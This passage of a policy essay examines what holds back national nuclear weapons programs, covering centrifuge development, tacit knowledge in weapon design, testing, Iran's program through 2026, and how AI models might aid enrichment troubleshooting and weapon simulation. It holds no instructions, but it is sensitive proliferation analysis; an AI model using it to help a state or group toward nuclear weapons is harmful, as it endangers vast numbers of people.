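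Iran had run its program in secret for more than fifteen years when outsiders exposed it in August 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Iran first enriched uranium to reactor grade in 2006, roughly two decades after the program began. At least some of the later delay had causes other than a lack of skill. Saboteurs damaged Iran's centrifuges, assassins killed several of its scientists, and it accepted strict limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers. After the United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran moved much faster and was enriching to 60 percent within three years. Iran denies ever wanting a weapon, and in 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that it had halted its weapons work in 2003.

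### Seven years, then seventeen

Hymans counts seventeen states that made a firm decision to build nuclear weapons, though India's project was officially for a "peaceful" explosive. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded when he was writing, six had failed, and Iran's outcome was uncertain. The three successes took 5 years (South Africa), 18 years (Pakistan) and 29 years (North Korea), so their average of about seventeen years doesn't mean much.

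The decline in the success rate is harder to dismiss. Leaving Iran out, all seven early projects succeeded, but only three of the nine later ones did. If the starting date made no difference, the probability that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes is about 1 in 95. The decline is also the opposite of what one would expect, since the science was becoming better known.

Hymans does not think the NPT explains the slowdown, because programs had been floundering since the 1970s, and inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, because the states that failed were, on average, considerably richer per person when they started than those that succeeded.

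Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists do their best work when they control how it is done, and that political leaders mostly let them in states with strong professional bureaucracies. A ruler who can overrule everybody tends to interfere with technical decisions and promote flatterers, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes. Hymans argues that this happened in Iraq, where the scientists began with enthusiasm and lost it through years of distrust and bullying. China exploded a bomb after nine years despite Mao Zedong's rule, and Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and deferred to its experts. China's nuclear submarine project got caught up in the Cultural Revolution and went badly.

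But some of the six failures had other causes. South Korea gave up under American pressure, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and a war stopped Iraq. Without those three, the later record is three successes out of six, and the probability of such a lopsided split between early and late projects arising by chance is about 1 in 14, which is much weaker evidence. Hymans would object to leaving out Iraq, since he thinks it was nowhere near a bomb in 1991. He is probably right, but by his own count Pakistan also had no usable weapon after nine years, and it had one after eighteen.

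His figures also cover much more than enrichment. Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium about ten years after its leaders decided to seek a bomb, so a good part of its eighteen years came after enrichment had started to work. The slowdown is evidence that something held back later weapons projects, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from enrichment.

### Too much control, or too little

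Several scholars who admired Hymans's book still doubted that interference explains so much. In a collection of reviews by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union, where professionals generally had little autonomy, ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders respected the autonomy of this particular program. He may be right, but then we can't predict from the type of state how its leaders will treat their scientists.

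Gaurav Kampani's objection, in the same collection, is more damaging because he uses Hymans's own evidence on Iraq. Saddam Hussein mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they produced little. Their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, ran the project in an authoritarian way, kept its sections from talking to each other, and insisted on his own approach to enrichment over a proven one. The heavy political interference began only when Saddam's son-in-law took over in 1987. Kampani also blames a shortage of skilled people and a weak industrial base. He asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons if its way of governing ruined the nuclear project.

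Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), which compares Iraq and Libya using archives and interviews, fits this evidence better. Her explanation centers on the weakness of the state. Dictators often weaken institutions that might threaten them, and then have trouble supervising a long and complicated project. She argues that these leaders had less control over their nuclear programs than outsiders assumed. Qaddafi had dismantled much of Libya's ordinary government, and the country never came close to a bomb. Iraq had more of a functioning state and got considerably further.

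Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer therefore disagree about whether the scientists had too little freedom or too little supervision, but neither thinks missing information was the main problem. Even with a technical manual, Saddam would not have learned that Jafar was on the wrong track unless someone competent had been willing to read it and tell him.

Alexander Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, gives more weight to skill. He reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and found that none had significantly shortened its development time, despite foreign help. He argues that these states lacked tacit knowledge, which did not arrive with the equipment. He therefore wanted governments to concentrate on suppliers such as Pakistan, because their customers would continue to depend on them. Libya's unopened crates fit this argument well, but poor organization could also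 explain them. It is rarely possible to tell from the history whether people lacked a skill or their organization couldn't use the skill it had.

### Kemp's small teams

Kemp thinks that most of this makes centrifuges sound harder than they are. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, or 21 programs according to MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. According to his chapter, fourteen of the twenty countries developed weapons-capable centrifuges without foreign help. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives the number as thirteen in a piece about Kemp's journal article on the website LobeLog.) Where the dates are known, it took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic machine ready for mass production.

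The teams were often tiny. The British and American efforts of 1960 each had at most fifteen technical staff, with modest education and essentially no experience with centrifuges, and took about fifteen months. Britain then hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make the parts for its first pilot plant on an assembly line. Australia's program was the slowest independent one on record, taking almost six years to get a small cascade working, but it began with three people and never had more than six.

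Most of these programs date from the 1960s and 1970s, and anyone starting now would have better tools and far more published literature. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or goods whose export can be controlled. In a passage that Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes, he says this shouldn't be surprising, because nuclear weapons technology has not advanced in half a century while the abilities of states have grown.

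This is the best evidence against the idea that know-how is a strong barrier, but the 25 months cover only the development of a machine, not building the plant, running it and accumulating enough uranium for a bomb. Kemp regards those stages as a larger but technically easier job, which may be true of a well-run program but is less obviously true of Libya's.

The sample also includes only countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so it can be used to estimate how long successful programs take, but not what share of countries could succeed. Many of these countries were also industrial, such as France, Sweden, Italy and Japan. A team of fifteen in Britain could presumably order decent parts from local firms and hire machinists who had worked to high standards elsewhere, so the team relied on a good deal of know-how that the headcount left out.

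An early study by Union Carbide, a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. This seems roughly to match what happened later, except that much of the help was worse than the contractor imagined. The National Security Archive published the study with *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

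Kemp conceded to MIT News that states must know how to run a research program, and that domestic political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects this to remain a barrier for "a small subset of future proliferators". Hymans and Kemp therefore agree about Libya but disagree about how many countries resemble it. Hymans thinks most developing countries do, with exceptions such as India.

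Iran's record partly supports both Kemp and Hymans. Iran took about twenty years to enrich its first uranium in any quantity, which is far slower than Kemp's average and about what Hymans would expect. But it did learn. Hymans wrote in 2013 that Iran's slow progress left ample time for diplomacy, and eight years later Iran was enriching to 60 percent. This doesn't contradict his claim that badly run states take longer and fail more often, since he never said they could not succeed. Even so, Iran's record suggests that a program's slow progress in its first decades is a poor guide to its speed once its staff are experienced.

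### What a good adviser would have been worth

If Kemp is right, better technical advice mainly saves time. An adviser who halved Kemp's 25 months would save a competent team about a year. Jenkins notes that Kemp still sees some use in export controls, because a state that has to develop its own machines must spend time troubleshooting. A good adviser would reduce that time somewhat. A year is a small part of the two decades Iran needed, but it would have mattered much more to Iraq, whose centrifuge program was less than four years old when the war began.

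Montgomery's view implies that advice could help much more if it conveys the skill. The closest thing to a test is to compare Khan's customers, who got incomplete drawings of a difficult machine, with Iraq, which got experienced German engineers. Kemp also concludes from Iraq and South Africa that competent consultants can speed up a program, especially with hands-on guidance and well-annotated documents. Two cases are not many, and Iraq never finished, but they suggest that the useful part of the help was having someone to ask when a machine failed. An adviser who can answer questions but can't visit the workshop falls somewhere between the drawings and the engineers. In 2025 Montgomery extended his skepticism about new technologies to AI, and Allison and Herzog replied that AI is different because it might automate the transfer of tacit knowledge.

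Hymans expects the benefit of advice to depend on who receives it. He says foreign help can "supercharge" a well-managed project, while a badly managed one wastes it or even suffers from it. One of his examples is Argentina, where President Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of a secret laboratory on an island in the Andes. In 1951 Perón wrongly announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. In the process he lost the support of Argentina's own physicists, and the head of their association said he would serve the president only as a member of Richter's firing squad.

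Argentina was not building a bomb, but any ruler who can't judge scientists, as Perón couldn't, can't judge advisers either. If Hymans is right, well-run states would gain the most from good advice. In the same collection of reviews, Michael Chase names Japan and South Korea as the kind of countries likely to succeed quickly if they ever decided to build weapons. Other governments worry about these two much less than about Iran, partly because their alliances with the United States give them less reason to want a bomb.

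Advice might help a badly run program in ways that Hymans's argument tends to obscure. For example, a ruler could learn from a reliable outside opinion that his chief scientist is wrong. Perón lacked that information, and on Braut-Hegghammer's account, weak states have trouble getting it. The ruler would still have to ask, and to believe the answer over the word of a man he had appointed.

AI help could also make a government less dependent on scientists who don't want to help. Hymans thinks the reluctance of Iran's best scientists and engineers was probably a major reason for the country's slow progress. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb, but many of the scientists he needed had trained in the West and moved there, and some who stayed tried to restrain the program. Fuhrmann doubts that Yugoslavia's experience was common, and he notes that India clearly benefited from foreign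 training. Where scientists did leave or resist, good advice might have let less talented people do some of their work.

All of this matters most at the beginning of a program. By 2025 an adviser on centrifuges would have had little to teach Iran, Pakistan, North Korea, or countries such as Japan and Brazil that already run their own enrichment plants. A state that has reasonably capable engineers but no plant, and is in a hurry, would gain the most.

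## Weapon design, manufacture and testing: what a state with material must still learn

A state that has enough fissile material still has to design a weapon, build it and be confident that it will work. At the start of the Manhattan Project, some excellent physicists expected this part to be trivial. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium. In May 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory, from that autumn, were for a staff of 43, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

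Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh told this story in a 1995 article, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that designing and building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so people could lose the ability. Their article is the best-known case that a state with material still has a lot to learn. The best-known evidence against it is the 1960s exercise in which young physicists designed a bomb on paper.

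### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapon designers and computer specialists at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American design laboratory. By the late 1980s the designers relied on computer programs, which they called codes, that could have a million lines and ran on some of the fastest machines in the world. If anyone had turned the designers' know-how into equations, one would expect to find it in these codes.

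One weapon designer said that the computer codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive power pretty good if the real figure came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers had a feel for which results to trust, and beginners picked this up by working with them. A physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish learning the trade. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

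Few people had this experience. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from eighty around 1976. In 2005 Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, told Slate in *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus.

Manufacture also relied on knowledge that was not in the written instructions. Machinists' skill mattered even with computer-controlled tools, and for some checks no instrument matched a trained eye. When a part was nicked or scratched, the factory asked the designers whether it mattered, and Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Workers regularly had to use common sense to fill gaps in the specifications.

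These witnesses' testimony calls for some caution, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and it suited them to believe that only experienced people who kept testing could be trusted with the job. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some professional reason to do so.

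More importantly, these designers had spent their careers on very advanced weapons, which had to be as light and powerful as possible and left little margin for error. Their answers may therefore overstate how hard it is to build a simpler weapon. The two researchers accept that bigger, simpler weapons tolerate more error, and that the need for experienced judgment is more disputable in those cases, for which they use historical evidence.

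### Copies that took longer than the original

The dates in this table are theirs, and the years include the time each country spent making its fissile material.

| Program | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description of an American bomb |
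| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little, some of it from papers the Soviets had shredded |

The Soviet Union got a description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and decided that copying the bomb was the safest course. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to explain why he wanted as many as 70 people, and ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing.

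Besides the papers, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory that was supposed to spare Britain most of the labor. None had been involved in everything, though, and they often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. A 1944 plan for the whole British atomic research establishment, including reactor work, called for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. They changed the design twice and solved some problems only in the last months.

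Pakistan may have had the best start of any state, because US officials say China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had already exploded. One official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Even with the design, the Pakistanis took several years to master a crucial part of the work.

France apparently had no design to copy and took exactly as long as Britain, so having a design evidently did not make the job quick. But each of these countries was building reactors or enrichment plants at the same time, and the weapon designers may have had years to spare while they waited for material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this and refuse to estimate how long the weapon work would take by itself. The table does not support such an estimate either.

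Livermore is a clearer example because it could use the government's existing stock of material. It opened in September 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's documents but only a few people who had designed a bomb before. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first was so weak that the tower holding the bomb was still standing. Livermore had no success until March 1955. However, it chose to try something new when it could have copied a weapon that worked, so a more cautious newcomer might have done much better.

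Foreign newcomers did better. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have worked, which the two researchers admit is evidence against a strong version of their thesis. The main exception is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which produced a much smaller explosion than expected.

Iraq is the closest known case to a state that already has material and wants to make a weapon from it. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a lot of useful equipment and software abroad, but lacked skilled people. They had produced at least five successively better designs, none of them final. One inspector suggested that the planned bomb might go off if it fell from a desk. So when Iraq rushed to turn its French and Russian uranium into a bomb, it had no finished weapon to put the uranium in. It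 also had only a few months, and its engineers were probably trying to make the bomb small enough to fit on a missile, which made their job much harder.

States do most of the difficult learning while building their first bomb, and the later steps seem to depend less on tacit knowledge. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the move faster than the Americans had.

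MacKenzie and Spinardi saw reason for hope in this, because if governments gave up nuclear weapons and stopped the work for long enough, the skill would die with the people who had it, and anyone who wanted it back would have to relearn much of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later made the erosion of tacit knowledge part of a framework for permanent disarmament. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's article is more cautious than its reputation. They accept that a later generation would at least know that a bomb is possible, that the nuclear power and arms industries would keep some relevant skills alive, and that a modest program might find a shortcut to a crude weapon.

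### Three physicists at Livermore

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how far a newcomer could get toward a nuclear weapon with published information. The name came from US intelligence analysts' term for the next state to get the bomb, a prospect that worried them. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, gives the fullest account. The participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished physics doctorates, and Robert Selden, who joined in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year.

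They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. A supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. When they wanted an experiment, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers worked out what the result would have been, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

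The laboratory had expected this to take a year, and it took about three. The physicists chose the harder of the two approaches the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. Their final design was put through a hypothetical test in April 1967, but Dobson and Selden did not learn the result until after they had finished giving secret briefings on their work. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's summary report, then told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

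Government reviewers have blacked out most of the summary, including its major conclusions. According to the National Security Archive, the overall finding was that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a credible weapon. According to one sentence they left readable, the physicists considered their own design credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

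This is awkward for the idea that weapon design requires years of apprenticeship. Three people with no experience in the field did it part-time. They were not average, however. When somebody asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have managed it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had help that no Nth country would get. The Soviet and British programs put much of their effort into experiments, and at Livermore the experimenters could get a result from some of the most knowledgeable people in the world by writing a letter. (The answers were calculated, but by people who had seen real weapons explode.)

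A state with a design on paper also has much work left before it has a weapon. Dobson and Selden's design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but no shop ever used it. The summary assumes that the Nth country would have laboratories, factories and workshops, and it estimates that the plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million in the prices of the day and employ several hundred people. The British also had a clear list of parts but had trouble making them. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

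MacKenzie and Spinardi are probably right about manufacture and about advanced weapons, but they probably overstate the importance of tacit knowledge in designing a simple weapon. A state with good physicists could probably produce a plausible design within a few years. It would then need engineers and craftsmen to build it, and some way of knowing whether the design was right. Dobson and Selden had to be told that their design would work, and most countries have no one who could tell them the same about theirs.

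### Fogbank

Even the United States has had trouble remaking a warhead material it had made before. In 2000 it began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, which required a material code-named Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Nearly everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the facilities.

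The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the warheads, recognized the risk from the beginning. It planned to finish a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency ran short of money for the pilot plant and did less work there than planned. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

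The overrun was $69 million, with $22 million spent on solving the production problems, $23 million on a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the idle assembly plant ready. The overrun was around 2 percent of the estimated cost of the whole W76 program, so the episode was less catastrophic than some retellings suggest.

People usually cite Fogbank as proof that a country can forget how to make nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objected at the time to a newspaper story that made this argument, and thought the evidence did not show a decline in technical expertise. GAO puts most of the blame on management, noting that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. Bad management did waste half of those two years, but the agency needed them only because it had lost the knowledge of how to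 make Fogbank.

The agency had billions of dollars, a working pilot plant and three weapons laboratories, yet its original plan allowed two years to relearn how to make one material. A new nuclear state would face several such problems at once, although a simple weapon needs far less than a W76 does.

### What a test is for

The Navy wanted Fogbank rather than a substitute because warheads containing Fogbank had worked in nuclear tests. The laboratories' computer models were the best in the world, but in 2000 they were not good enough to show that another material would behave in exactly the same way.

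Political leaders learn from a test whether they have a bomb, but designers learn less than one might expect. A country that carries out one successful test knows that one device worked, but may not know exactly why. Designers can measure the total power of the explosion, though even that measurement is uncertain, and they cannot put instruments where they most want them. Several theories may fit the result. A designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a model could fit one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, without anyone knowing which. The United States devoted 10 to 30 percent of its tests to studying the physics instead of trying out a particular weapon.

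Simple first weapons need much less testing than compact or thermonuclear ones. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without exploding any. A state that accepts a large, inefficient weapon can leave a generous margin for its own mistakes, but it gives up that margin when it tries to fit a warhead on a missile. All the states that openly claim to have thermonuclear weapons have tested, and the physicists at Livermore would not have trusted even their own thermonuclear design without a test.

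Israel is harder to fit into this pattern. It probably has dozens of warheads, some of them probably for missiles, but it has never acknowledged a test. In 1979 a US satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that many specialists think was an Israeli test. Persistent reports also describe French help in the early years, and help from a country that has tested can partly substitute for testing. The same goes for Pakistan in the years when it had weapons but had not yet tested them. If it really did have a Chinese design, that design had already been tested.

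Suppose a state that has never tested a weapon has five of them and thinks each has a 70 percent chance of working. If the doubt is about workmanship, so that each weapon might fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about a quarter of one percent. If the doubt is about whether the design works, either all five work or all five fail, and the chance that they all fail is 30 percent. Building more weapons solves the workmanship problem but not the design problem, while a test removes most of the doubt about the design.

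An enemy would still be taking a great risk by relying on that 30 percent. An untested bomb may be good enough for a government that only wants to deter an attack, but less so for generals who plan to use it.

### The price of a test, and why simulation is a poor replacement

A state that tests a nuclear weapon now risks detection and sanctions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, but its organization has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the explosion was weak and many of the stations had not yet been built. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

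Even preparing for a nuclear test can expose a state's weapons program. In 1977 the Soviet Union, and then the United States, spotted a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both countries and others.

A test also uses up a bomb. A state with material for two weapons would lose half its arsenal and reveal to its enemies that it probably has only one left. Such a state has good reason to test late or never, and to seek confidence in its design by other means.

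The United States is the usual model for relying on simulation. It stopped underground testing in 1992 and has since maintained its arsenal with supercomputers and smaller experiments. But *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an article from the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that senior managers at Los Alamos and Livermore say the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on the judgment of their scientists. Those scientists can check their codes against more than a thousand past American tests. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that nobody used a new code until it had correctly predicted the results of earlier tests.

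A country that has never tested a nuclear weapon has no test results to check its calculations against, even if its computers are faster than anything Los Alamos had in the 1980s and its physicists write excellent software. The physicists could compare parts of the calculation with published physics and with experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. Those checks might well be enough for a simple weapon with a wide margin, but they become less convincing as the weapon gets smaller and more complicated.

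Experienced laboratories can also trust their models too much. When the United States refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, the agency assumed that modeling would produce a sound component and that a physical trial would only confirm this. GAO reports that not all of the trials succeeded, and the schedule had no time for failures. Older designers recalled that during the voluntary test moratorium that began in 1958, confidence in the computers' results grew as more time passed since the last tests, and one said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

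A state can get around some of this by stealing test data or obtaining a proven design from a friendly state. But simulation is generally most useful to states that already have weapons and a long record of test explosions, and so need it least.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most important current case of a state that has most of the material for a weapon but, as far as anyone has shown, no weapon. Its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium would need only a little more enrichment to become weapons-grade. Fortune (2025) reports that US intelligence agencies judged in May 2025 that Iran had not begun a weapons program but had put itself in a better position to produce a device if it chose to. Some Iranians probably had weaponization experience from before 2003, but most of it was more than twenty years old.

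On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of air strikes on Iran, during which the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists, some of them in their homes. Israel's ambassador to France said at least fourteen had been killed and that their deaths had set the program back by years. One of them was Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

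Most outside specialists doubted that this could be decisive. Grossi said soon after the strikes that nobody could undo Iran's knowledge, and the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament much the same. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US State Department nonproliferation official, expected the dead men's replacements to be less qualified but to complete the work eventually. Like the ambassador, he expected a delay, but neither could say how long it would be.

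MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die without passing it on. If they are right, killing fourteen specialists does more damage than burning their files. The United States had only about eighty fully experienced designers at its peak, so losing fourteen could hurt even a large program. By the American designers' estimate, training replacements properly would take five to ten years.

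The Nth Country Experiment, by contrast, suggests that weapon designers can be replaced. Three beginners produced a credible design in three years, so Iran's universities could surely supply people to do the same, and they would have earlier work to build on. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of the pre-2003 work from a warehouse in Tehran, which showed that Iran had kept good records, unlike the makers of Fogbank. But the archive cannot replace the practical experience of those who did the experiments. How much Iran has lost therefore depends on how many other people took part and whether they had taught anyone younger, and outsiders don't know either.

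It also depends on what kind of weapon Iran would want. A large, crude bomb would require the least from the survivors, but Iran's air force could hardly deliver it to Israel. A missile warhead would have to be compact, the kind of weapon that Iraq struggled with and that benefits most from testing. Iran could also explode a crude device underground to show the world that it had one. Its stock is large enough to use some for this purpose, if Iran can still reach the material.

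The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began, and in September 2026 the agency still could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of the stock survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iranian officials have said that Iran no longer enriches uranium because its plants were damaged, the Arms Control Association reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

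Inspectors have never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

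The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Targets in the war that followed included nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. After three months of fighting, the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear program had hardly changed, Shafaq News reported. By 1 October, seven months into the war, talks had stalled and President Trump was wondering aloud whether to "blow up" the country or make a deal, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026*.

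In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming normal inspections while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since the first strikes. A few days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its program had not succeeded so far.

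Two rounds of bombing have therefore left Iran with fewer plants and fewer experts, but it probably still has most of its enriched uranium. As a result, a lack of know-how is a larger part of what keeps Iran from building a weapon than it was in early June 2025. The attacks may also have given its leaders a stronger reason to want one.

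## What AI could and could not add to a state program

A state program can lack several kinds of know-how, and an AI model can supply some of them much more easily than others. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied how physicists learn to build one another's instruments, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they never realized that others needed it. The second is bodily skill, such as a machinist's touch. The third belongs to a group, and people acquire it by working in the group. In a weapons program, that group is mostly the organization, with its habits about who checks what and who may complain.

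### What people could have written down

Khan's centrifuge drawings left out a lot that someone could have written down. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that they didn't include the designers' reasons for choosing one material or dimension over another. An engineer who doesn't know the reason for a feature can't tell whether it is safe to change.

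A language model could help with this. It has learned much general engineering from published text, so it can often suggest why a designer made a particular choice and keep answering questions until the engineer understands. It can also find and summarize old papers that a small team would not have time to read.

Bajema and Zarka doubt that AI would add much to a state program, because they think a model is only as good as its training data. The basic science of nuclear weapons is well documented in public, but the important design details are classified, so a public model has probably never seen them. They add that models sometimes produce plausible nonsense, which a user needs considerable expertise to recognize.

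The lack of secret data matters less for problems that a capable person could solve by reasoning. The young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment worked out a bomb design without classified data, and a model that reasons well about physics could presumably do part of that work. But reasoning alone cannot explain why one workshop's parts keep cracking, and it was not enough for the makers of Fogbank to recover a lost process. Solving such problems takes data that do not exist until somebody runs the experiment.

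A program that runs experiments also creates its own data. Bajema and Zarka expect that only advanced states could afford to build custom models from this data, because doing so takes computing power, careful data preparation and specialists. They are probably right, but an engineer can also give a general-purpose model a folder of test reports and ask what they have in common. This is much cheaper, and a fairly poor program could do it.

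### Finding the fault

A model is probably most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose a team needs twelve attempts to get a machine working, and each attempt takes four weeks to build and one week to analyze, for a total of sixty weeks. A model that made the analysis instantaneous would save twelve weeks, while one that suggested better experiments and cut the attempts to six would save thirty.

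Experienced engineers are valuable largely because they make good guesses about what to try next. A model can also generate such guesses, and its training data describes far more failures than any one person has seen. But it has no direct experience of the particular machine a program is working on, so its guesses depend on the staff measuring the right things and reporting them accurately.

An experiment published by OpenAI gives some idea of what AI could add to a state program. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had the GPT-5 model try to make a standard molecular biology procedure more efficient. The model worked through several rounds of laboratory experiments and introduced a new mechanism. This is closer to a state program's situation than a beginner asking a chatbot for instructions, because a professional laboratory provided the equipment and measurements. However,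 a failed experiment of this kind is a minor loss, while a failed run in an enrichment plant can destroy machines that took months to make.

In Bajema and Zarka's survey, specialists thought AI could help to improve and troubleshoot enrichment, but that a shortage of data and the complexity of the process would limit that help. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the nuclear questions, most from the United States and allied countries. Their answers are informed guesses, like most of the evidence in this field.

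Models can also do engineering calculations and write the software for them. Montgomery lists programming, riding a bicycle and designing nuclear weapons as skills that people can't explain and have to learn by practice. AI models have since become very good programmers, so machines can learn some skills that people can't explain. But the models had an enormous amount of public code to learn from, and running a program shows at once whether it works. Weapon designers publish very little, and their experiments are slow.

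With AI, a state with few programmers could get simulation software far more easily, though it would still have no test explosions to check the results against. Scientists who can check the output will get the most from this help. Allison and Herzog used OpenAI's o3 model to check the mathematics in their article and debug their simulation code, then reviewed its work themselves.

### Skill in the hands

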